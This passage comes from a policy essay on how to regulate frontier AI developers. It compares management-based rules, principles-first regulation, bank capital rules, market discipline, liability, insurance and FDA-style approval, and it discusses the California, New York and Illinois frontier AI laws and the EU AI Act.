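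Under a management requirement, a company can write an excellent plan and remain dangerous. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators must be involved at several stages of a firm's work, and that "good management" is ambiguous. A legislature that chooses this approach because it lacks expertise will still need experts to judge the plans.

### Starting with principles and writing the rules later

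Schuett and colleagues propose that lawmakers begin with broad principles, for instance that developers must reduce the risks from their systems to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers complied, and the government would urgently build up its own expertise. As good practice emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into specific rules.

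The proposal asks, for each requirement, how specific it should be in legislation, in an agency's regulations and in voluntary technical standards. A regulator could already write a precise list of the information developers must report about their models. A duty to check training data for dangerous material should stay abstract for now, because nobody knows the full range of harm that data can cause. Requirements for a company's policy on when to pause development should also stay abstract for now, because experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities.

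Several of the reasons concern knowledge. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and most of the people best able to improve them work for the developers. If the law leaves the method open, a company has a reason to look for a better one. A regulator that could not have designed a safety plan may still be able to tell a good one from a bad one. Uncertainty about what a principle requires would be hard on a small business, but Schuett and colleagues think companies with millions of customers and market values in the billions can cope with it.

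They also assume that developers' interests diverge from the public's, which is harder to fit into the proposal. By their own test, this divergence calls for either prescribing specific behavior or supervising closely. They choose close supervision, but admit it is unclear whether the divergence favors principles or precise rules, because firms may exploit a vague principle but may also follow the letter of a precise rule while ignoring its purpose. The whole sequence therefore depends on the supervisors. If a legislature enacts the principles in the first year but doesn't fund the expert supervisors until the fifth, developers will come close to regulating themselves for four years.

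Judging a plan is plausibly easier than writing one when the plan covers a security procedure or a chain of responsibility. This is less plausible for a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because an official who reads the developer's evidence may overlook the same things the developer did.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific technical requirements and shifted toward principles from the 1990s, after those requirements had proved burdensome without preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues reply that nuclear technology came out of a military program, so regulators initially knew more than the industry did. The reply is fair, but the history shows that a maturing technology does not automatically bring more rules. The proposal also does not specify when a principle should become a specific rule. A statute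 could set a date by which the regulator must either write a rule on, say, testing for biological weapons capabilities or publish its reasons for waiting. Toner and Fist suggest a useful intermediate step, in which developers first report which tests they run and the regulator later makes the best ones compulsory.

### Bank capital as a test case

Bank capital rules show how firms can exploit a precise requirement when they have decades to study it. Basel I, the 1988 accord, sorted assets into five risk weights from 0 to 100 percent. Any loan to an ordinary company had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed capital equal to 8 percent of the loan whether the borrower was among the safest companies in the world or close to bankruptcy. Since riskier borrowers paid more interest, a bank could raise the return on its capital by selling its safest loans and keeping the rest.

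Banks also found ways to change an asset's legal form without changing its risk much. The examples below use the Basel I weights as American regulators applied them.

| What the bank does with $100 million | Capital before | Capital after | Effect on its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an unused 13-month credit line to a company with a 364-day line that it expects to renew | $4 million | None | Almost none |
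| Sells company loans but agrees to bear the first $3 million of losses | $8 million | $3 million | The bank keeps most of the likely losses |
| Swaps home mortgages for top-rated securities backed by other mortgages (from 2002) | $4 million | $1.6 million | Depends on whether the rating is right |

The 364-day credit line became a standard product because the accord required no capital for unused commitments of up to a year. The mortgage swap did more damage, because many top-rated mortgage securities lost their ratings in 2007 and 2008, and banks that had held little capital against them needed rescue. Politics also affected the weights. European rules let banks treat Greek government bonds as risk-free until 2012, when private holders lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

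Regulators responded to each round of avoidance with more detailed rules. *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, gives the length of Basel I as 30 pages, Basel II as 347 and Basel III as 616. Basel II had let large banks estimate risks with their own models. Haldane and Madouros reckoned that the number of calculations a large, complex bank needed to work out its capital had grown from single figures to several million.

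They then tested whether the detail helped. Among about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, they compared those that later failed or needed rescue with those that survived. The two groups' risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly, but their leverage ratios did. The leverage ratio is a much simpler measure, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets without weighting the assets by risk.

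The two measures can disagree. A hypothetical bank with $1 trillion of assets, an average risk weight of 20 percent and $20 billion of capital has a risk-weighted ratio of 10 percent, which looks healthy, but a leverage ratio of only 2 percent. Losses of just over 2 percent of its assets would make it insolvent. Such losses are very unlikely if the risk weights are right, but if they are wrong, or the bank chose its assets because they are wrong, the 10 percent ratio is little evidence that the bank is safe.

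Defenders of risk weights have good replies. A leverage ratio requires the same capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky company loan, so a bank that faces only that limit has a reason to sell the bond and make the loan. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from about 100 banks in a single crisis. And the leverage ratio may have predicted failure well partly because many countries did not yet enforce one, so banks there had little reason to manipulate it. Once it constrains banks, they will look for ways around it too, as they did with the year-end figures used to calculate systemic importance scores.

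The Basel Committee eventually adopted both measures. Basel III requires the highest-quality capital and a few close substitutes, together called Tier 1, to equal at least 6 percent of risk-weighted assets and at least 3 percent of total exposures. The invented bank would need $12 billion under the first test and $30 billion under the second, so it would fall short. The second test is stricter whenever the average risk weight is below 50 percent. In 2017 the Committee also limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models, by requiring its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the figure the standard formula gives.

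This experience suggests that AI regulation should not rely on one elaborate score. If a law lets a developer release any model that scores below a certain level on a test of dangerous knowledge, the developer has a reason to train for the test, and the regulator will then have to revise it. A second measure of a different kind, even a crude one, makes the rule harder to game, because improving one number need not improve the other. The banks' experience also suggests that avoidance can begin long before lawmakers are ready to respond; sixteen years passed between Basel I and Basel II.

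### What the three states fix

American states have so far mostly avoided this problem by requiring developers to publish their safety practices without prescribing them. California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and required them to be able to shut their models down. He then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as much narrower than the earlier bill. SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0.

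New York's RAISE Act began with different definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment that became law in March 2026 brought it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) regards this as a welcome departure from the patchwork of state laws that many had feared. Illinois followed when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, as reported in WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The main differences that remain, most of which the Future of Privacy Forum has set out, are these:

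| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Regular filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

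All three require large developers to write and publish a frontier AI framework. It must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its measures to reduce that risk, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its internal governance, and its own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must include their risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.

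The laws thus set the topics and the timetable, but the developer decides how much risk is too much, which tests to run, and how to respond to a bad result. This is a fairly pure form of management-based regulation. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls transparency the act's main regulatory tool. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that extends beyond these three states.

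AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, in part because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. This improves on a voluntary pledge because a company that breaks its published framework now risks a penalty. But it also encourages developers to make vague commitments. Everyone can see when a developer breaks a promise to stop training once a model reaches a specific score, while a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" is hard to break, so the more careful company takes on more legal risk. The California and New York laws also don't require an independent expert to assess whether the framework is good enough.

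Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit of safety practices by an independent third party, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* when the bill passed. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but needs something to compare the framework with to judge whether it is too weak. A licensing system for auditors might supply common methods, but the law does not create one.

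From 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions and thresholds in the state's frontier AI law need updating (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The legislature would still have to pass any changes.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts more of the requirements in the law itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

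Words such as "adequate" are open to interpretation, and a code of practice clarifies part of what they require. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign has to show this some other way. Meta refused to sign in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

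That chapter is more specific than anything in the American state laws. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model at about the time of release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But each company still chooses the level of risk it will accept, though it must justify that choice to the AI Office. European officials therefore have more to enforce than the American states do, provided they are willing to say that a company's chosen level is too high.

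The duty to report serious incidents depends heavily on how the Act defines them. The definition covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to listed harms, including death, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Read literally, it would exclude a case where a model broke into a computer system but did no lasting damage. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and had not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason, and it favors interpreting the duty according to its purpose.

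Under the Great American AI Act, a 2026 US House discussion draft, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Regulators would then hear about near misses and could learn from them before anyone died. They would also receive more reports of trivial events, so the definition would need some other test of seriousness.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

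When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it modeled the law on European product safety rules and classified AI systems by their intended use. The proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The GW Regulatory Studies Center observes that such a model is more of a service than a product. Lawmakers had to add separate duties for these models while negotiating the bill.

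| Date | The law | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is the best-known large language model |
| November 2022 | Governments and Parliament are still working on their positions | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on duties for general-purpose models | GPT-4 has been available for nine months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI introduces o1 the next month |
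| August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to new models | At least 30 models have passed the Act's compute threshold |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce them with fines | Washington has already used export controls against two Anthropic models |
| August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply | – |

The duties began to apply four years and three months after the proposal, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, the 63 months from proposal to enforcement cover ten generations. It is fairer to the EU to count from December 2023, when negotiators settled the main terms for general-purpose models, because lawmakers did respond to ChatGPT before they finished the Act. That count gives 32 months and five generations. The code of practice, which the Act called for by May 2, 2025, was more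 than two months late. The Commission published it on July 10, leaving companies 23 days before the duties applied.

Despite the slow procedure, the duties to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks made as much sense after o1 as before it, because they do not depend on how a developer makes a model capable. The compute threshold went out of date faster because it was based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities would come mainly from large training runs. The Commission can at least amend that threshold without a new act of Parliament. Neither California's Department of Technology nor the proposed American Under Secretary would fully have that power.

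California moved faster. SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047. One reason is that a legislature can require companies to publish their safety plans without first agreeing on what a safe plan contains. Reporting deadlines, penalties and record-keeping duties can stay unchanged in a statute for years without much harm. Test methods and numerical limits need an agency that can tighten or loosen them by a fixed date, based on published evidence. The old requirement should stay in force until the new one is ready.

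## Market discipline: disclosure, liability, insurance and investors

State officials in California, New York and Illinois can penalize a developer that breaks its published safety plan. If the plan itself is too weak, most of the pressure to improve it has to come from customers, investors, insurers and courts.

That pressure builds in four steps, and each has its own requirements:

1. Outsiders learn that a firm is taking a risk. The facts must be public or cheap to obtain, because an investor who pays for research bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else.
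2. The outsiders bear part of the loss if something goes wrong.
3. They charge the firm more or take their business elsewhere. A customer can leave only if a rival offers something comparable.
4. The firm reduces the risk. Its managers must care about the extra cost or lost business, and must be able to tell what caused it.

Bliss and Flannery (2001), in *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, divide market discipline into monitoring, in which investors assess a firm's condition, and influence, in which the firm responds to them. If investors monitor a firm well but have no influence over it, a regulator can use a falling share price as a warning but can't rely on investors to keep the firm safe.

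Investors also differ in how much risk they want the firm to take. Bondholders receive the same interest however well a gamble turns out, so they mostly want the firm to avoid default. Shareholders keep the gains, so they may welcome a bigger gamble. An AI developer that raises most of its money by selling shares has few investors who naturally prefer caution.

### Whether investors notice risk

Most research on monitoring uses subordinated bank debt. If a bank fails, holders of this debt are repaid only after depositors and most other lenders, so they have good reason to watch the bank. Economists check whether riskier banks pay a larger spread, which is the extra interest on the debt over a Treasury bond of the same maturity.

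In the early 1980s, bond investors hardly demanded higher yields from riskier banks. The US government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984 and protected its creditors, and the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that 11 banks were too big to fail. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, studied 422 bonds from 83 banking organizations between 1983 and 1991. They found that the link between a bank's risk and the spread on its bonds grew stronger in the later years, as the government became less willing to protect bondholders. They concluded that investors could distinguish safe banks from risky ones, but cautioned that this did not prove markets could control banks.

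Part of the early weakness may come from missing data. A bank in trouble may put off selling bonds, so the observed sales come disproportionately from banks that expected good terms. *A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt* (Covitz, Hancock and Kwast, 2004) corrected for this, partly by using supervisors' confidential ratings, which the banks' managers knew and investors did not. After the correction, spreads on new bonds reflected risk throughout 1985 to 2002, even in the years when rescues seemed most likely. Banks that put off selling bonds because they fear the price are also under some market discipline.

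Size and complexity still seem to weaken monitoring. *Bond Market Discipline of Banks* (Morgan and Stiroh, 1999) compared 574 new bank bonds with about 3,500 from other companies. For a given credit rating, banks paid about the same spread as other companies, and banks that moved into trading or credit cards paid more. But the link between a bank's assets and its spread was weaker for large banks and for banks that were hard to understand, as measured by disagreement between rating agencies. This is discouraging for AI, where even specialists disagree about which tests reveal a dangerous capability.

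### The effect of an expected rescue

Brookings (2016) illustrates how the prospect of a government rescue lowers a bank's borrowing costs. Suppose an investor sees a 1 percent chance each year that a large bank will fail and expects to lose 40 percent of the investment if it does. The expected loss is 0.40 percent a year. If the investor also thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the government would prevent the loss, the expected loss falls to 0.10 percent. The bank can then borrow 0.30 percentage points more cheaply without becoming any safer.

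That happens to match an estimate from real data. Deniz Anginer, an economist, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2014 that the largest financial institutions had an average funding advantage of about 0.30 percentage points a year between 1990 and 2012. On $100 billion of debt, that is worth $300 million a year. The link between risk and spreads was also 75 percent weaker for these institutions than for smaller ones.

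Economists disagree about how much of this remains. Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2022), in *The End of Market Discipline?*, extended the data to 2020 and found no difference by size after 2012, once the Dodd-Frank reforms were under way. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, used a model of bank valuation and found a smaller change in expectations. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), market prices before the financial crisis implied about a 5 percent chance that the government would let creditors of the largest American banks take losses. The figure later rose to as much as 20 percent. The increase raised the banks' wholesale borrowing costs by roughly 170 percent, after allowing for their risk of insolvency, but the chance of a rescue in the model still averaged about 87 percent.

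No law promises AI developers a rescue, but investors may come to expect one if hospitals, banks and the armed forces depend on a single company. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance data centers, then withdrew the remark after criticism. A government that wants investors to watch these companies should plan how it would keep essential services running without protecting shareholders and lenders.

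### Whether firms respond

The evidence that investors influence managers is weaker than the evidence that they monitor them. Bliss and Flannery followed 107 US bank holding companies from 1986 to 1997 and examined 18 measures of managers' actions, such as changing dividends. They counted influence as beneficial if movements in share and bond prices predicted an action and the action then raised those prices. Their main tests found no clear case of this. In a rougher test that looked only at the direction of the effects, shareholders appeared to have a significant good influence in eight cases and a bad one in four, while bondholders appeared to have a good influence in eight and a bad one in seven.

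In a comment published with the paper, the economist Raghuram Rajan pointed out that if market discipline works very well, managers avoid the mistakes that would upset investors, and a researcher finds no reaction to study. The price may also fall furthest when investors are sure that nobody will fix the problem, so no action would follow the largest drops. *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies* (Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues, 2014) used a different method, comparing each bank's volatility with that of the best performers among similar banks, and found that managers did adjust their strategy after a bad signal from the stock market. Investors probably do influence managers, but too unevenly for a regulator to rely on.

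Comparisons between countries are more favorable to market discipline. *Reassessing the Rationale and Practice of Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Barth, Caprio and Levine, 2007) draws on a survey of about 300 questions that now covers 152 countries. Where the law made banks publish reliable information and gave investors reason to use it, banks lent more, operated more efficiently and demanded fewer bribes from borrowers. Moving a country from the bottom quarter of the private-monitoring index to the top quarter would be expected to cut the share of firms reporting bank corruption as a major obstacle by more than half.

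But private monitoring did not make banking systems more stable. Hirtle's *Public Disclosure and Risk-adjusted Performance at Bank Holding Companies* found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks that disclosed more earned better returns for the risk they took, except during the financial crisis. Disclosure seems to improve everyday conduct more than it prevents rare disasters. For AI, that makes it a promising remedy for unreliable products and misleading sales claims, but a much weaker one for catastrophic risk.

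### What investors missed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though its two main weaknesses were visible in public data. Many of its deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Its bonds had also lost value as interest rates rose. Both problems showed up in figures for the first quarter of 2022, a year before the run, according to *Reading the Panic* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

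The New York Fed economists measured how closely each bank's share price moved with those of banks that had these weaknesses. They found no detectable link on average in January and February 2023. After the run began in March, they found a clear link for only about a third of listed banks, and banks' finances in late 2022 did not predict which ones. News coverage did much more to explain which banks investors worried about.

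Seay and Kimble (2025), in *Pricing Tail Risks*, judge investors more favorably. Among 297 listed banks, those with many uninsured deposits already had lower returns before the failure, as did those with little capital after counting losses on their assets. Investors had apparently not priced the combination of the two, which made a run so dangerous. Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2023), in *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*, likewise found that the market had anticipated only part of the risk.

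Investors in AI developers could face the same difficulty, because two models that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. Bank investors had decades of comparable figures and still missed a combination of two familiar risks.

### When supervisors keep what they know secret

American bank supervisors generally keep their findings confidential, and the law stops banks from publishing their own examination ratings. Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt argue in *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that this secrecy weakens market discipline. Investors trust supervisors to watch banks, so they watch less carefully themselves, and prices don't reflect what supervisors find. Supervisors knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank as early as December 2021, but its shareholders learned how serious they were only days before it failed.

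The usual defense of secrecy is that bad news could start a bank run. Mehran and Spatt reply that managers who expect disclosure will fix problems sooner, and that a leaked list of supervisory concerns about seven regional banks caused no run. Their reply is reasonable for early, minor concerns but less convincing once a bank is close to failure, and they don't propose a rule for disclosure during a crisis.

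Confidential oversight may also help investors. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* examines an unexpected cut in what small bank holding companies had to report to the Federal Reserve. The companies' market value fell sharply, which suggests that shareholders had benefited from regulatory checks whose results they could not see.

The main argument for secrecy in banking is that bad news could make depositors run, which hardly applies to AI developers because they have no depositors. However, publishing a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. If officials test a model and tell only the developer what went wrong, though, customers may take the completed test as reassurance. A regulator could instead publish the general finding and its seriousness at once, and the technical details after the developer has fixed the fault.

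### When liability works better than regulation

Courts can discipline firms even when investors and customers do not. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, even if no official tells it how. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulation: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, how likely it is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

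Liability has an advantage over regulation when the firm understands its risks better than a regulator does. This is usually the case for ordinary faults in AI products, such as a coding agent that deletes a customer's files. The developer can find the cheapest fix, while a regulator might prescribe the wrong one. The advantage is smaller for risks from capabilities that nobody has discovered. A regulator that sees test results from every developer may even learn of a danger before some of the developers do.

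A company that can't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. The largest AI developers can afford to compensate a customer for lost files or a family for a death, but none could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

The threat of a lawsuit is also much stronger for some harms than for others. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, though it was also under political pressure to act. The case had an identifiable victim, a record of the conversations and a single company to sue. If a criminal uses several models to plan an attack, the victims may never learn which ones, and each developer can argue that the criminal was responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive should make some claims easier by treating software as a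 product and letting courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products sold after December 9, 2026.

Liability is usually much cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with firms that cause harm, while a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. Checking thousands of small businesses would be very expensive. But the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, and checking them costs little compared with what they spend or the damage they might do.

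Together, the conditions favor liability for common harms with identifiable victims and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell recommended using both, because a regulator will overlook some risks and some firms will escape lawsuits. This is a reason to be cautious about proposals to give developers liability protection in exchange for certification.

### A loss too large for the owners

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year.

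The owners have too little reason to pay for safety, and they may even gain from added danger. Suppose a shortcut doubled the chance of disaster and added $300 million to annual profit. The owners' expected loss would rise by $100 million, so they would be $200 million better off, while society would be $700 million worse off.

These figures overstate how much victims could recover through the legal system. Most of a young technology company's value comes from expected future profits, which would largely vanish after a catastrophe. The owners could lose $100 billion while the victims collected only a fraction of that amount.

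The gap between the owners' expected loss and society's is wider at smaller companies. If the developer were worth $1 billion, its owners' expected loss would be $1 million a year, a thousandth of society's. Rules that apply only above a revenue threshold can therefore exempt the developers with the least to lose. A pension fund with shares in most large companies, by contrast, would also lose money on its other holdings if an AI disaster damaged the economy. That gives it a stronger reason than the founders to want caution, but this only helps if the fund can influence the developer's decisions.

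### Insurance, extra damages and better disclosure

Compulsory insurance could make developers pay the missing cost in advance. In the example, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year, and a developer that halved its risk would save $500 million a year. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers, as they inspect factories and ships.

No insurer could pay out on such a policy, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, together had less than $1 trillion of capital in 2025. A realistic requirement of, say, $10 billion would hardly change the incentive, because it would raise the amount at stake only from $100 billion to $110 billion, against possible harm of $1 trillion. Insurance is more useful where a small company could cause a medium-sized accident. If fully insured, a developer worth $1 billion that might cause $10 billion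 of damage would pay a premium for the whole risk. Even then, the premium encourages safety only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. A flat premium would leave the company with less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance, because the insurer would bear its losses.

The American nuclear industry shares the cost of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large reactor site has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to worry about one another's safety. A similar pool of AI developers would provide more money than any one policy. However, the nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of losses above the cap.

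In 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid AI risk instead of pricing it. In January, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist firms sell cover for narrower failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is 0.03 percent of the harm in the example.

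When an insurer excludes AI losses from a policy, the insured business has to bear that risk itself and may choose its AI supplier more carefully, which puts some pressure on developers. But an exclusion that covers every AI product doesn't reward the safest developer for its extra care. Insurers have little past data on losses, and they fear that a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

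Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a different remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when a developer caused a small harm through conduct that could have led to a catastrophe. In the example, the people who control the company bear none of the $900 million of expected harm each year. If the same weakness led to three successful lawsuits a year over smaller accidents, extra damages of $300 million in each would cover that amount. The developer would pay while it was still solvent and had time to change.

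A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened, and the parties' experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of more than nine times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. Punitive damages of $300 million for a $10 million loss would be 30 times the compensation. Some of the worst disasters may not be preceded by a smaller accident, and then there would be no case in which a court could award the damages.

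Better disclosure is more practical, but the banking evidence suggests that publishing more documents will not be enough. Investors overlooked Silicon Valley Bank's figures until the bank was in the news. Developers could report a short set of standard facts, including serious incidents and how outside testers' results differed from their own. They could also say which of their systems could become more dangerous together. A regulator could publish a yearly assessment of each company, which would put the findings in the news before an accident happened.

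### Investors and courts in the fall of 2026

Anthropic's October 26 filing to sell shares to the public gives public shareholders almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. A single share held through a company belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Unhappy shareholders won't be able to replace the board, but they will be able to sell, which lowers the share price and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money or pay staff in stock.

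Preventing shareholders from removing the board weakens market discipline in the usual sense, but it could make safety better or worse. Shareholders often prefer more risk than the public would, and a board they can't remove is freer to delay a profitable model. The same protection would help a careless board stay in place, and a pension fund with shares across the economy would have no effective vote. Safety then depends heavily on the trustees and founders, whose judgment outsiders can't easily check.

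On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers included Nobel and Turing Award winners, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers objected that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The statement gave prospective investors a prominent public warning before the IPO, but it will be hard to tell whether they acted on it, because a low price for Anthropic's shares could reflect the general fall in AI shares.

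That fall had other reported causes. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on November 5. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. These are risks to the investors' own money. News reports are an imperfect guide to why people sell, but they give no sign that investors were penalizing developers for potential harm to others. A developer under this kind of pressure might cut spending on safety as readily as on chips.

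Some campaigners have gone to court without waiting for an accident. On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit uses California's law against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order to stop would come before any harm, so it wouldn't depend on whether a company could pay damages. But the plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property. A judge would also have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, without the staff or continuing access that a regulator would have.

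The suit also cites the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If developers' candid statements become useful evidence against them, their lawyers will advise them to say less, and outsiders will have less to monitor. American aviation law limits this problem by barring the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for AI incident reports would encourage developers to be frank with a regulator, but victims would still need another way to obtain the underlying facts.

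## Approval and licensing: permission before release or before operating

The judge in the San Francisco lawsuit will have only the evidence that the two sides bring, whereas an approval authority could demand tests before deciding. The burden of proof would also move to the developer, which would have to persuade officials that its model was safe enough to release. In the lawsuit, Public Citizen has to persuade the court that the companies should stop.

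### Products, firms and renewals

People use "licensing" for several different powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime, but the bill would require approval of each advanced model before its release. A bank charter instead authorizes a company to operate. Some licenses also expire, so the holder has to justify renewing them.

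| | Product approval | License for the firm | Periodic renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A new drug | A bank charter | A US nuclear reactor license |
| What the authority reviews | Test results, manufacturing and labeling for one product | Owners, managers, business plan and capital | Whether the aging plant can still run safely |
| When | Before sale | Before the firm opens | After 40 years, then at least every 20 |
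| What it can refuse | Sale of that product | Permission to do business | Permission to continue |

In a product review, the regulator would assess what one AI model can do and how well its safeguards work. In a license review, it would assess whether the developer can protect its model weights from theft and whether anyone at the company has the authority to halt a training run. It would check both again when the license came up for renewal.

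A developer that fails to get a new model approved can keep selling the old one, but a developer without a license has to stop operating. Officials will therefore find it easier to refuse a product than to close a company. License renewal strengthens their position a little because the license expires unless the company justifies renewing it, so officials don't have to prove a violation.

### How a drug reaches the market

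Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both powers over new drugs:

1. The company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks the FDA to let it begin trials on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object.
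2. In Phase I, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose.
3. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients take it, which gives a first indication of whether it works.
4. In Phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment.
5. The company submits the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff check the analysis and may inspect the factory. For a standard application involving a new compound, they aim to decide within ten months of accepting it for review.
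6. The FDA approves the drug or explains what is missing. After approval it can require more trials, change the warnings or have the drug taken off the market.

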